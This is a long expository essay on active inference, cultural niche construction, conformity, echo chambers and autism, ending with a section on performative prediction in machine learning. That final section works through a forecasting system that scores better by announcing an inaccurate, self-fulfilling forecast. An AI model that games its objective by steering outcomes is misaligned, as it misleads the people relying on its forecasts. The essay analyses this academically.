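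Ramstead and colleagues use "landscape of affordances" for all the actions a place makes possible for a population, and "field of affordances" for the ones that attract a particular person at a particular moment. People can sit on a bench in a bus shelter, sleep on it, or stand on it to see over a crowd. A tired passenger notices that she can sit there, but she may not notice that she can sleep there, because people in her town don't sleep on benches.

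### Habits of noticing

The difference between the passenger's landscape and her field depends partly on attention. A regime of attention is a community's shared, trained habits of noticing. In active inference, attention means giving more weight to signals the brain expects to be precise, as the nurse did with the better thermometer. These signals change beliefs more, so what a learner attends to largely determines what she comes to expect.

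Suppose two children watch the same ten greetings. One has parents who keep pointing out who is older, and she notices that the younger person spoke first in nine of the ten. The other watches who is taller and finds that the taller person spoke first in five. Only the first child has learned something that helps her predict the next greeting. She will probably greet older people first herself and correct her little brother when he forgets. Her brother then encounters both the pattern and the prompting that taught it to her.

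Ramstead and his co-authors hypothesize that this loop between shared attention and shared expectations is the main way people acquire conventional affordances. They report no experiment of their own.

A community can also train people not to look at one another. Strangers in a city avert their eyes and avoid talking to each other, which the sociologist Erving Goffman called "civic inattention". Ramstead and colleagues count this as a regime of attention too. To avoid meeting anyone's eyes, a passenger in a crowded lift has to keep track of where the others are looking.

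### Inferring what others expect

Veissière, Constant and colleagues (2019) use the title of *Thinking through other minds* to mean inferring what other people expect of the world and of how to behave in company. They claim that other people's expectations are the main source of the regularities that humans use to predict and organise behaviour. *Cultural Affordances* had already summarised this idea by saying that people behave as they expect others to expect them to behave. For example, a woman in a lift faces the door because she expects the others to expect it, though nobody taught her to.

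Suppose a visitor arrives at a bus stop in a country where she doesn't know whether people queue, and thinks there's a 50% chance that they do. She sees five people standing in a line. She would expect to see a line nine times in ten if queueing were the custom, and one time in ten if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, her belief in the custom rises from 0.5 to 0.9. She concludes that the five expect her to go to the back, and does so, which means the next visitor sees a line of six.

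When the visitor acts on her inference, she adds to the evidence she drew it from. This helps to explain how customs persist without instruction, but it also means that a custom can rest on very little evidence. Suppose three people each judge whether a custom exists, and each is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently and all agree that it does, the probability that they are right is 0.93. If two of them copied the third, the probability is still 0.7. A newcomer who can't tell independent judgments from copied ones will be too confident, and a harmful custom can spread this way as easily as a useful one.

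It is less clear whether this process requires people to think about minds. Ramstead and his co-authors report a long debate among anthropologists about societies where people say that nobody can know another person's inner states. They answer that people can take someone's perspective implicitly, by learning to act as others expect without forming any belief about what they think. This makes the theory easier to apply to every society, but it also makes thinking through other minds hard to tell apart from ordinary learning. For example, a man may go to the back of a queue because he understands what the others are thinking, or only because he has learned that people frown when he walks to the front.

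A less familiar situation could separate the two. Suppose the passenger at the front of the queue leaves to buy a newspaper and comes back. Several people who arrived in the meantime don't know she was there before, so she explains before rejoining the line. If this is new to her, she can anticipate their objection only by working out what they have and haven't seen. A passenger who had learned only from other people's frowns would find out about the objection after people reacted.

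### From act to habit at a bus stop

*Regimes of Expectations* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2019) describes how such customs get built into places. A regime of expectations is a cultural group's characteristic set of expectations about the world. Some of these expectations are in people's brains and some are in their surroundings, and repeated action connects the two in a loop.

1. A bus company opens a stop on a grass verge. Passengers who arrive early stand nearest to the sign because they want a seat, and later arrivals stand behind them. Nobody has made a rule.
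2. Their feet wear a strip in the grass, running back from the sign.
3. A newcomer sees the strip, and usually some people standing on it, and infers that she should join the end.
4. After a few weeks, she walks to the end of the line without considering any alternative. Her feet deepen the strip, and new passengers see her standing on it.

Like the maze modellers, Constant and his co-authors represent the environment's side of this loop with counts. Suppose the new stop begins with a count of 1 for orderly lines and 1 for disorder, so a newcomer has an even chance of finding a line. After eight orderly days the counts are 9 and 1, and the probability is 0.9. One disorderly day then lowers it to 9/11, or 0.82. At an old stop with counts of 90 and 10, the probability is also 0.9, but a disorderly day lowers it only to 0.89. The more people have acted on a cue, the less each new action changes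 it and the better newcomers can learn from it.

The example depends on two kinds of memory, one in the ground and one in the passengers. If the company rerouted the bus and all the passengers at the stop were new, they could learn from the strip where people had stood, but not that walking to the front makes people angry. On a paved street there might be no strip, and the queue would disappear with every bus. Only the passengers' memories would then preserve the custom, and each passenger would learn it only from the others.

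Traffic lights, which Constant and his co-authors use as their main example, fit the loop less well. An authority installs the light, and drivers don't change the lamp by stopping at it. Repeated stopping builds up their association between red and stopping. If every driver in a town began to ignore the lights, the lamps would stay the same but lose their influence.

Constant and his co-authors note that a single user can't easily change either a traffic light or a worn path. If drivers could turn a red light green whenever they liked, they would take little notice of it.

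### Cues of obligation

A deontic cue indicates what a person ought to do, and Constant and his co-authors call its contribution to a choice its deontic value. Such a cue can spare people a lot of reasoning about each other. Without a traffic light, a driver at a junction would have to predict what the other drivers will do, which depends on what they expect her to do, and so on without end. With a light, all the drivers know who should stop.

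In the model, expected free energy covers the information and the preferred outcomes that a policy would bring. Deontic value adds a direct link from an observation o to a policy π. Leaving out a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the rule is

ln P(π|o) = ln P(o|π) + ln P(π)

P(π) is how likely the agent would be to choose a policy by expected free energy alone, without the cue. P(o|π) is how often the cue accompanies that policy. Suppose a driver has learned that the light at a certain junction is red 90% of the time when people stop and 1% of the time when they drive through. Seeing red then multiplies her odds of stopping by 90. Without a light, she would stop half the time at noon, because of the traffic, but only one time in ten at 4 AM.

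| | Probability of stopping with no light | With a red light added to deliberation | With a red light and no deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 AM | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The table shows a problem with the claim that cues save effort. The rule includes P(π), so a driver who followed it would still have to work out expected free energy before adding the effect of the light. She saves that work only if she leaves P(π) out, as in the last column, and then she behaves the same way at noon and at 4 AM. Many habits do work like this, but saying that cues replace deliberation then requires an extra assumption about when people stop deliberating, which isn't part of the rule.

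Both papers discuss a driver at a red light at 4 AM, but they explain her behavior differently. In *Cultural Affordances*, a red light on an empty street may afford driving through, because the driver infers that nobody is there to judge her. In the 2019 paper, deontic value doesn't vary with the agent's preferences or her uncertainty about the context, yet the paper also suggests that regimes of expectations could explain why some people stop at 4 AM and others don't. A theory that allows both outcomes needs to specify which drivers will stop, or it is open to Sun and Firestone's objection to added predictions.

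Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing similar junctions with and without lights, by day and by night. If a red light's influence is fixed, it should multiply the odds of stopping by the same number at every hour. If only half of drivers stopped for red at 4 AM, when one in ten would stop without a light, the light would have multiplied the odds by 9 instead of 90. That would suggest that drivers take account of who is watching.

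The rule also leaves out what makes a cue signal an obligation. P(o|π) records how often a cue accompanies an action, but many cues accompany actions that nobody is obliged to perform. A desire path across a park results from repeated walking, persists, and leads most newcomers to follow it. It meets all the rule's requirements, but people don't blame someone who takes the paved way round. A park may even forbid walking on the grass. Constant and his co-authors define deontic cues as denoting an obligatory social rule, but their mathematics doesn't represent the obligation.

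To represent an obligation, a model would need to include how other people react when someone breaks the rule. Suppose a man pushes into a queue. If a woman watching had only predicted that people would queue, she slightly lowers her estimate of how likely they are to do so. If she thinks people ought to queue, she objects and still believes he should have waited. This is again the difference between a belief and a preference, except that here the preference concerns other people's behaviour as well as her own.

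### Communication

People also change one another's expectations by talking and pointing. Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2019), in *A World unto Itself*, propose that natural selection has given humans a prior belief that their mental states are aligned with those of other people. On this view, communication is a way to gather evidence for that belief. When a child points at a dog and her father looks at it and smiles, his response is evidence that they see the world alike. Words and gestures that serve this purpose well stay in use, and the next generation learns them as part of its surroundings.

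The account also explains why close friends need few words. Vasil and colleagues use the term "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and feelings that people infer they share. Someone who knows Turkish folklore will understand the name "Karabasan", but other listeners need to be told that it is a terrifying creature that appears during sleep paralysis. Common ground reduces a listener's uncertainty before the speaker begins, much as the oil on one stone reduced the young monkey's uncertainty.

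Vasil and colleagues call their paper a narrative review, and the evidence comes from earlier developmental research:

- Infants begin to point at things for other people at between nine and twelve months, in every culture where researchers have looked.
- In a 2004 experiment by Liszkowski and others, infants who pointed were dissatisfied when an adult ignored them, failed to share their emotion, or didn't look back and forth between them and the object.
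- Apes that humans have raised sometimes point for humans, but only to get something they want, and never for other apes.

These findings support the idea that humans have an unusual motive to share attention. Michael Tomasello, the psychologist whose work the review builds on, had already proposed such a motive, so the findings don't show that it takes the form of a prior belief. A belief alone would explain pointing poorly. An infant who was certain that her father already shared her interest in the dog would have no reason to point. She points because she wants him to share it and isn't sure that he does. Vasil and colleagues describe the prior both as a belief that minds are aligned and as a preference for actions that provide evidence of alignment, and it is the preference that explains pointing.

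They also cite an experiment in which pairs of preschool children could each take a small reward alone or cooperate for a larger one. The children communicated more when cooperating was riskier, but a child who cared only about the reward would do the same. If the joint reward is worth 4 to each child and the reward for acting alone is worth 1, a child should cooperate when she thinks her partner is more than 25% likely to do so. If the reward for acting alone is worth 3, she needs to be more than 75% sure, so it makes sense to talk first. The infants' dissatisfaction is better evidence for a motive to align, because the infants weren't trying to obtain anything else.

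### Is inference about minds necessary?

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2020), in *Skill-based engagement with a rich landscape of affordances*, object that *Thinking through other minds* makes the learning of culture too individualistic. They accept that living things minimise free energy and that other people are useful sources of information. But on their reading of the paper, an individual perceives an affordance by holding a belief, a good bet about what she can do. Learning a culture then means acquiring the right beliefs, and they can't see what the environment would add to those beliefs.

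A passenger who knows the custom of queueing may still have to look at the people in front of her to see where to stand. In the 2019 model, the environment also stores the results of calculations. A red light, for example, stores one that drivers would otherwise have to repeat. People could in principle carry all this in their heads, but that would take more memory and effort, and they would have to update it whenever anything changed.

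Kiverstein and Rietveld are more convincing about how customs guide people who already know them. They describe learning as an "education of attention", in which other members of a practice train a newcomer until the relevant affordances stand out for her. The experienced passenger then responds directly to the sight of the line. The direct link from cue to policy in *Regimes of Expectations* has much the same effect. The accounts therefore differ mainly on newcomers and unusual situations, such as when the passenger returns with her newspaper.

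They also reject the division between natural and conventional affordances. A path through a park looks like a natural affordance because it depends on firm ground and working legs, but it exists only because people have kept walking there. This is a good example against any sharp division, but the two kinds still differ in what happens when people's expectations change. If a park bans walking on the grass, the path is as easy to walk on as before, but if a traffic rule is cancelled, the traffic light loses its meaning.

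*Skilled we-intentionality* develops a similar view of group activities such as playing in a band or following a local custom. It treats them as matters of skill, but also requires participants to be sensitive to whether their performance meets the others' expectations. The competing accounts therefore agree that other people's expectations affect what a skilled person does, but disagree about whether she has to infer those expectations or can simply respond to the situation.

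In *TTOM in action*, Veissière, Constant and colleagues (2020) reply to commentaries on their article by refining their concept of culture and clarifying what the free energy principle adds to it. They move closer to their critics by treating cognition as embodied and emotional, and they say the theory still has to take into account emotional valence, differences between individuals, and history.

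### Whether a culture has a boundary

If individuals minimise free energy, groups might too, and a culture would then gather evidence for its own model. In *Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems*, Ramstead, Constant and colleagues (2019) extend the theory from cells to societies. They report that Bruineberg, Casper Hesp and Kirmayer doubted whether Markov blankets suit social groups, which can be too short-lived or unstable to have them.

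Their answer is that living systems owe some of their stability to their niches. At the bus stop, for example, the people in the queue change every few minutes, but the sign, the timetable and the worn strip remain, so each new group forms the same line. This is a reasonable account of how a pattern can outlast its members. It doesn't show that the queue has a model or gathers evidence for one, because the visitor and the other passengers made all the inferences.

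*Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* focuses more on individuals. "Protention" is the philosopher Edmund Husserl's word for the immediate anticipation of what comes next, such as the next note of a tune. The paper proposes to model how members of a group come to share such anticipations through dialogue and so get better at predicting one another. A band playing without a conductor would be an example, and each player's expectations could be in her own model.

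### What experiments on people have tested

Constant and his co-authors write that their model "remains purely theoretical" and that experiments and simulations are needed to test whether cues of obligation explain conformity. But they argue that several well-known findings are consistent with it.

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to compare the sizes of simple shapes after others in the room had given wrong answers, and some went along with the group. In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard varied the kinds of influence and found that people conformed partly for approval and partly because they treated the others' answers as evidence. In a 2012 experiment, Morgan, Laland and others found that participants did better at comparing objects when they used other people's choices. They adopted the majority's answer only when enough people had given it and the participants were unsure of their own ability.

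Constant and colleagues interpret this last pattern as the effect of growing counts in the environment. The pattern also follows from Bayes' rule alone, without any reference to free energy or lasting changes in the environment. If each of the others is right 70% of the time, a person who is 60% sure of her own answer should change it when one other person disagrees. A person who is 95% sure should keep her answer when three people disagree and change it when four do. Toelch and Dolan had already published a Bayesian account of how norms influence perception. Constant and colleagues say theirs goes further by explaining how the cues form, but the conformity experiments don't test that explanation.

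Constant and colleagues also use Wason's selection task as an example. A participant sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is an E on one side, there is a 2 on the other". Only 10–20% of people get it right alone, while groups that discuss it reach about 80%. Constant and colleagues suggest that people do better in groups because they rely on cues from others and from context.

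Deferring to the majority, however, would make groups do worse than individuals. If five people each had a 20% chance of being right, a majority would be right only 6% of the time, but at least one person would be right 67% of the time. So the groups probably succeed because someone who has the answer can explain it to the rest. The task shows that other people help us reason, but not that they do so by giving us cues to follow.

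Their third example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Chimpanzees accept almost any offer, whereas humans often reject unequal ones. Constant and colleagues attribute the difference to humans relying on third parties and shared cues. But people who simply dislike unfair treatment would reject the same offers, so the result fits both explanations.

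Experimental work has begun to use the theory's vocabulary. *Neurophysiological correlates of interpersonal discrepancy and social adjustment*, a study of pairs of people making decisions together, names a regime of expectations among the sources of conformity. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* argues that research on social decisions has concentrated on reward and punishment and overlooked people's motive to reduce their uncertainty about others. Someone who asks a stranger "is this the queue?" gains only information. A theory based on expected free energy predicts such questions, but so does any theory in which people value information for its later use. Stronger evidence for expected free energy would be questions that people take trouble to ask even when the answer can't affect anything they do.

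Simulations have so far modelled only part of this loop. Nomura and Horii's fourteen agents make artefacts that other agents keep and learn from, but they have no rules that anyone ought to follow. Constant and colleagues planned to simulate several agents with different preferences acting on a shared environment, and then to compare the results with how people find their way through a virtual environment.

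An experiment of that kind could test the part of the theory that the conformity studies leave out. Participants would cross a virtual town one after another. Some would see the tracks of everyone who had gone before, while others would see no tracks. Halfway through, the researchers would move the destination so that the usual route was no longer the shortest. If the tracks store a custom, newcomers who can see them should keep to the old route for longer than those who can't. The researchers could also show a third group identical tracks but say that rain had made them. If that group followed the tracks just as closely, the participants would be responding to the tracks themselves, and their beliefs about other people's expectations would matter little.

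## When a predictable environment harms the people in it

A newcomer who follows old tracks to a destination that has since moved loses a few minutes. Other inherited arrangements drain people's savings or damage their health, and they can be just as easy to predict. If niche construction is self-evidencing, altered surroundings will tend to fit the expectations of those who altered them, but they won't necessarily be good for anyone who lives there.

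### A pasture that feeds a herd for 28 years

Biologists call niche construction negative when it lowers the survival or reproduction of organisms living with the result, often including the ones that caused it. Overgrazing is an example.

Suppose a pasture holds at most 100 units of grass. Each year the grass grows by half its current amount multiplied by the share of the pasture that is bare, so 50 units grow by 0.5 × 50 × 0.5 = 12.5, the most the pasture can produce in a year. A herd then eats 14 units. If the pasture starts full, the herd eats its 14 units every year for 28 years, while the grass shrinks from 100 units to 4. In the 29th year only 6 units are available. A herd that ate 12 units a year could have stayed indefinitely, with the grass settling at 60 units.

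For 28 years, both herds get the full stomachs they expect, so their surprisal is equally low. An animal that also tracked the height of the grass and looked far enough ahead could tell the difference, and overeating would then have a higher expected free energy. But if each animal lives for ten years, the first two generations never go hungry and the third inherits the damage, because ecological inheritance includes ruined pasture as well as good soil.

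In 2018, Constant and colleagues covered only positive feedback, which can involve harmful changes as well as helpful ones. Feedback is positive when a change promotes more of the same change, and negative when a change limits itself. When the grass runs out, negative feedback limits the harm, because animals starve, fewer of them graze, and the pasture may recover. Positive feedback can make harm worse. The old, oily anvil in a grove without nuts attracts monkeys, who leave more oil, which attracts more monkeys.

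### Customs that cost everybody

Suppose every family in a village borrows money for lavish funerals because each thinks the neighbours expect them. A lavish funeral costs 10 units more than a plain one, but a family would pay 12 to avoid the disapproval a plain one would bring, so each family chooses the lavish one. If they all switched to plain funerals together and nobody disapproved any more, each would be 10 units better off.

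The custom is very predictable. A newcomer who starts with one count for lavish funerals and one for plain ones, and then sees 50 lavish funerals, gives the next one a 51/52 probability of being lavish, or about 0.98. The surprisal of another lavish funeral is about 0.02 nats. Each family that complies adds to this evidence, even if every family would be glad to see the custom end.

Van de Cruys and Heylighen (2020), in *The dark side of thinking through other minds*, raised this kind of worry about the theory of cultural learning proposed by Veissière, Constant and their co-authors. They think the theory could contribute a lot to the study of how cultures evolve, but that using it for this reveals dark implications that Veissière and his colleagues had not exposed. They conclude that researchers should move beyond ideas of fitness centred on memes (units of culture that spread by copying)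 or on organisms that minimise free energy, towards a view centred on the social system.

On a meme-centred view, the village's funeral custom would be fit because people copy it. On an organism-centred view based on free energy, each family would be fit to the extent that it knows what to expect. Someone studying the social system would ask what the custom does for the village as an organisation. It may show who belongs, or keep the moneylenders in business. Van de Cruys and Heylighen cite research on how uncertainty leads people to extremism, and on behavioural and emotional mechanisms that serve social control. This research fits the idea that an organisation can last by giving its members certainty in ways that harm them.

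The self-evidencing account could explain why a harmful custom survives, but it doesn't provide a standard for judging the custom. A village may hold together for centuries while its families stay in debt.

In their reply to the commentaries, Veissière and colleagues said they planned to apply the theory to biases in what people come to believe, and to add emotional valence, meaning how good or bad a state feels. The plan to add valence suggests that the theory could not yet be used to judge whether a predictable life was also pleasant.

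### Who adjusts to whom

Bruineberg and colleagues used a maze to explore differences in how easily an agent and its environment change. When the environment is another person, such a difference can also determine which of them adapts to the other. The maze had only one agent, so it doesn't test this.

Suppose Anna and Ben share a flat and want to eat together. Anna expects dinner at eight, with a precision of 9, and Ben expects it at six, with a precision of 1. If they settle on the precision-weighted average, they will eat at 7:48, which is 12 minutes earlier than Anna expects and an hour and 48 minutes later than Ben expects.

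Constant and colleagues measure fit by the sum of the agents' free energies. If Anna and Ben both come to expect the agreed dinner time, this sum is the same whether they agreed on six, seven or 7:48, so it doesn't depend on which of them gave way. It would indicate a misfit only if Ben's model still gave a high probability to dinner at six, because he preferred that time and his experience had not changed the preference.

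A person may also refuse to adjust for reasons other than confidence. A landlord who controls the boiler doesn't need a precise belief about the right temperature, because the tenants can't change the setting. To the tenants, a landlord who is certain and one who doesn't care are equally rigid. Neither confidence nor control makes someone right. The simulated songbird with the more precise belief would have taught the other its song even if that song was worse. People using a scheduling program that never revised its defaults would likewise adapt to them, whether or not they were good.

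### Agents who read the neighbours they agree with

On many questions, people can't check the facts soon, or at all, so they rely on one another. Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference*, simulated how this can produce an echo chamber, a group whose members mostly hear opinions they already hold.

Each agent in the simulation tries to work out which of two incompatible claims, Idea 1 and Idea 2, is true. At every step it posts one of two hashtags and reads a hashtag from one neighbour of its choice. It can't see its neighbours' beliefs, so it infers them from the hashtags it reads, assuming that a hashtag matches its author's belief 73% of the time. Albarracin and colleagues chose this figure as a middling level of reliability, without trying to make it realistic.

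The agents choose whom to read based on the information they expect to get, and in some runs partly out of habit. They have no preferred observations, so they don't read like-minded neighbours for comfort.

The bias arises because each agent assumes that posts are more reliable when their author holds the correct Idea. An agent leaning towards Idea 1 therefore expects more reliable posts from neighbours who seem to hold Idea 1, and it tends to read them. The agents can read any neighbour, but they expect to learn less from those who disagree, whereas in many earlier models of opinion a fixed rule stops agents from taking in views too far from their own.

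This belief also makes repetition look like evidence. Suppose the bias raises the reliability of a correct neighbour's posts from 0.73 to 0.95. A reader is undecided between the Ideas but already sure that her neighbour holds Idea 1. She expects the neighbour to post the matching hashtag with probability 0.95 if Idea 1 is true and 0.73 if it is false. Each time she sees that hashtag, her odds on Idea 1 rise by a factor of 0.95/0.73, or 1.3. After ten readings she believes Idea 1 with probability 0.93, although she knew from the start what the neighbour thought.

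Albarracin and colleagues first simulated a single agent with two neighbours, each of which repeated a different hashtag. If the agent's bias was strong enough, or it was confident enough that its neighbours would not change their minds, it became convinced of one Idea and kept reading the neighbour who agreed with it. When its bias was strong, it usually sided with whichever neighbour it happened to read first.

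They then ran groups, typically of 15 agents, for up to 100 steps, with 100 runs for each combination of settings. A random network, with the same chance of a link between any two agents, determined who could read whom. The modellers varied the chance of a link, the strength of the bias, how often agents expected their neighbours to change their minds, and how fast they formed reading habits.

Albarracin and colleagues expected bias and habit to split the groups into opposing camps, and extra links to bring them to agreement. They also expected agents who thought their neighbours fickle to be harder to polarise. Such an agent becomes less sure what a neighbour thinks the longer it goes without reading that neighbour, so it has a reason to check again. They report that the model reproduced echo chambers and that habits made them worse. Once agents were certain enough, their views became very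 difficult to change.

The simulation can show that a bias in individuals is enough to divide a group, but it can't explain why people would have that bias, because the modellers built it in. The general mechanism extends beyond this model. *Science and sanity* notes that in computational models, changes in the weight given to expectations or to outside sources can produce fixed beliefs similar to delusions. The simulated network stays fixed, so the agents don't choose their neighbours, but they do shape one another's beliefs, which then produce the posts they expect to read.

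The simulation contains no fact about which Idea is true, so no agent can be wrong or suffer for it. Suppose instead that the Ideas were about whether a well was safe, and that its water made people ill only after 20 years. Those who trusted the well would read reassuring posts from one another, predict them accurately and feel healthy, like the herd in its first 28 years.

### People whom the shared niche doesn't fit

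An arrangement can also suit most people and harm a few. Constant, Bervoets and colleagues (2018) discuss autism in these terms in *Precise Worlds for Certain Minds*. They start from a hypothesis by Van de Cruys and others (2014) that autistic people give high weight to prediction errors whether or not the context makes those errors informative.

For example, a bus normally comes within a few minutes of 8:00, and one day it comes at 8:10. A passenger who gives this delay a weight of 0.1 will expect the next bus at 8:01. One who gives it a weight of 0.8 learns too much from random variation, so they will expect the next bus at 8:08 and miss it if it comes at 8:02. Social situations are harder still, because the same remark can mean different things from one day to the next.

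A person who can't easily discount such variation can try to live where there is less of it. Constant and colleagues see the routines and strict order that many autistic people prefer as a form of niche construction. They describe a woman in Britain, known as AB, who had been collecting and sorting objects in her flat since she was 16. Each object reminded her of where she got it and what she was doing at the time. She said that if someone took them all away, "I wouldn't know who I was any more."

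AB's niche does for her what much of the niche construction literature says a niche should do, but she also comes to depend on it. Constant and colleagues suggest that this explains why, as autistic children develop, repetitive behaviours tend to decline while insistence on sameness persists or increases. On their account, children have less need for the behaviours once their surroundings are predictable, but become more dependent on those surroundings.

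The evidence for the hypothesis about precision is mixed, as Constant and colleagues acknowledge. In one study, autistic and non-autistic participants did not differ consistently in how they used prior knowledge to recognise degraded images. In another, autistic children adjusted how fast they learned in a changing environment much as other children did. The point about misfit doesn't depend on the hypothesis, because it requires only that people differ in what they find predictable and that most of the shared environment suits the majority.

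*Intercultural Cognitive Pragmatics as a tool for understanding autism* also suggests that social difficulties may come from a mismatch between a person's sensory processing, expectations and cultural norms of communication, and not from an inability to understand other minds. If so, the difficulties should depend on who else is present. In *I Accept Them, They Accept Me, We Enjoy Our Time Together*, autistic adults said they valued the mutual understanding in their relationships with other autistic people, and that it helped them feel safe and accepted. They also described the effort and limits of these relationships, so a shared diagnosis didn't guarantee a good fit. Showing how much the company matters would require comparing these relationships with the participants' other ones.

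Adding up free energies can hide a misfit of this kind. Suppose 20 people work in an office where colleagues drop hints instead of saying what they want. Nineteen of them predict a colleague's next action with a probability of 0.9, and one, who can't read the hints, with a probability of 0.3. Their surprisals add up to 3.2 nats. If everyone spoke plainly, the 19 would find it less familiar, and all 20 would predict with a probability of 0.8, for a total of 4.5 nats. By the sum, the office where people drop hints is the better niche, although the twentieth person's surprisal is 1.20 nats there and would be 0.22 if everyone spoke plainly. A rule based on the worst-off person would favour plain speech, and free energy doesn't determine which rule to use.

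Constant and colleagues favour mutual adaptation, and compare it with how societies adapt to blindness and deafness. They don't reject medication or therapy, but they think help should mainly provide good social and physical conditions rather than make autistic people process uncertainty in the typical way. They accept that some autistic people may face insurmountable challenges even with support. Their recommendation rests on a moral view about who should bear the burden of a mismatch, because the free energy of the pair would fall just as far if the autistic person did all the adapting, if they could.

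### Whether preferences can supply a standard of welfare

A standard of welfare would have to measure an environment by something that doesn't change merely because people get used to their surroundings. It would also have to include delayed harm, as in the pasture, and weigh one person's difficulty against the convenience of 19 others.

Defenders of the theory can reply that low surprisal means more than getting used to things. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* emphasises that an agent's model must be biased towards favourable observations, so that it suits the agent's preferences instead of being as accurate as possible. Under such a model, an observation is surprising if the agent doesn't want it. The lavish funerals count against the village's custom because the families would prefer to be out of debt, and the late dinners count against Ben's arrangement as long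 as he wants to eat at six.

This amounts to a preference theory of welfare, on which people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they prefer. One standard problem with such theories is that people can come to prefer what they are given. The tenant on the busy street learned to prefer the noise level of her room, so she had no reason to soundproof it. By that preference she is well off, even if she sleeps badly. Counting only inherited preferences would avoid this problem, but the sealed room with its intravenous drip would then be an ideal home, because it satisfies inherited preferences for a certain temperature and blood sugar level.

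People's preferences may also rest on mistakes. Villagers who believe the well water is safe prefer to drink it. Expected free energy is useful here because it separates beliefs from preferences. A modeller can correct the belief that the water is safe, leave the preference for good health unchanged, and calculate what the villagers would then choose. If they planned far enough ahead, they would stop drinking from the well. Many philosophers who hold preference theories make the same correction, counting only the preferences a person would have if well informed.

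If preferences concern only observations, even informed ones leave out things that people care about but will never observe. A farmer may want her pasture to feed her grandchildren after her death, but she won't be there to see whether it does. False reports that the grass was thriving would satisfy a preference about observations as well as a healthy pasture would. A modeller could deal with the false reports by defining her preferences over states of the world instead, but would still have to decide whether the grandchildren's hunger matters if the farmer doesn't care about it. The farmer's preferences can't settle that, just as the preferences of the 19 office workers can't settle how much the twentieth person's difficulty should count.

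Defenders can therefore derive part of a standard from preferences, as long as they say which preferences count and how to combine different people's preferences. To check whether people have merely adapted their preferences to their circumstances, defenders could let them live under both arrangements before choosing. Ben might eat at six for one month and at 7:48 for another, then say which he would rather keep. If he chose 7:48, that would be some reason to think that the later dinner suits him and that he hasn't simply given way. This test isn't available for the farmer's grandchildren, who can't try both arrangements before she decides how many animals to keep.

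## Trained systems that change what they are predicting

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her a higher interest rate, and the larger repayments then make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduces its subject with this example and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The term comes from the philosophy of language, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later research. A "performative utterance" is a sentence such as "I promise", which does what it describes.

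Machine-learning researchers have to specify the score that a system should improve, so they can calculate when it would raise that score by changing the world to suit its model. Nobody can yet do this calculation for an organism such as a beaver.

In supervised learning, a training program adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to minimize its average loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, on a set of examples. The usual theory assumes that the examples come from the same distribution whichever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replace that fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases and outcomes once a model with parameters θ is in use. In the language of active inference, D(θ) is the generative process, written as a function of the model.

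A model can do well in such a world in two ways:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that it brings about. Its developers could collect new data and retrain it, and they would get the same model back.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is scored on the data that the candidate itself would bring about.

Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data distribution. Under this assumption, a model has no lasting effect on its environment after its developers withdraw it.

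### One forecast with two answers

Suppose a website announces, before each Friday's concert at a small club, the probability θ that it will sell out. People who read that a concert will probably sell out hurry to buy tickets. The probability that it does sell out is 0.3 + 0.5θ, so it ranges from 0.3 to 0.8. The website scores itself by squared error, which is (1 − θ)² if the concert sells out and θ² if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is

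p(1 − p) + (p − θ)²

The first part depends on how unpredictable the concert is, and the second on how far the forecast is from the truth.

If the website begins by announcing a forecast of 0, 30% of concerts sell out. It retrains on those results and announces 0.3, and 45% sell out. It then announces 0.45, then 0.525, and gets closer to 0.6 with each retraining. When it announces 0.6, 60% of concerts do sell out, so the forecast is accurate and retraining no longer changes it.

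A system that took its own influence into account would instead minimize the expected loss with 0.3 + 0.5θ in place of p. That loss simplifies to 0.30 − 0.10θ, which is lowest at θ = 1, so the website would announce that every concert is certain to sell out.

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Loss from unpredictability | Loss from inaccuracy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
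| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

So 0.6 is the stable forecast and 1 is the optimal one. The forecast of 1 is less accurate, since one concert in five does not sell out, but it scores better because it makes the concerts more predictable.

The result also holds if the website minimizes average surprisal instead of squared error. Announcing 1 would then give infinite surprisal to any concert that didn't sell out. The best announcement would be about 0.82, and 71% of concerts would sell out. Average surprisal would be 0.638 nats, against 0.673 for the accurate forecast. Accounts of self-evidencing use this measure, and by it the website would have more evidence for its model when it overstated the sellout rate by 11 percentage points than when it forecast accurately.

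How much a system can gain by optimising through its influence on what it predicts depends on the direction of that influence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) calls traffic predictions self-negating, because drivers jam the route that a program recommends. Suppose that forecasting a traffic jam with probability θ keeps some drivers at home, so the actual probability of a jam is 0.8 − 0.5θ. The stable forecast is 0.533, the optimal one is 0.525, and their losses differ by about 0.0001. A system that optimised through its own influence would gain almost nothing in this case, because a stronger warning makes a jam less likely and so makes the warning less accurate.

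### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the world, meaning how far the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the model. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ, so that each set of data has one clearly best model, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For the concert forecast, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.5 for the concerts. The distance does halve each time, from 0.3 to 0.15 to 0.075.

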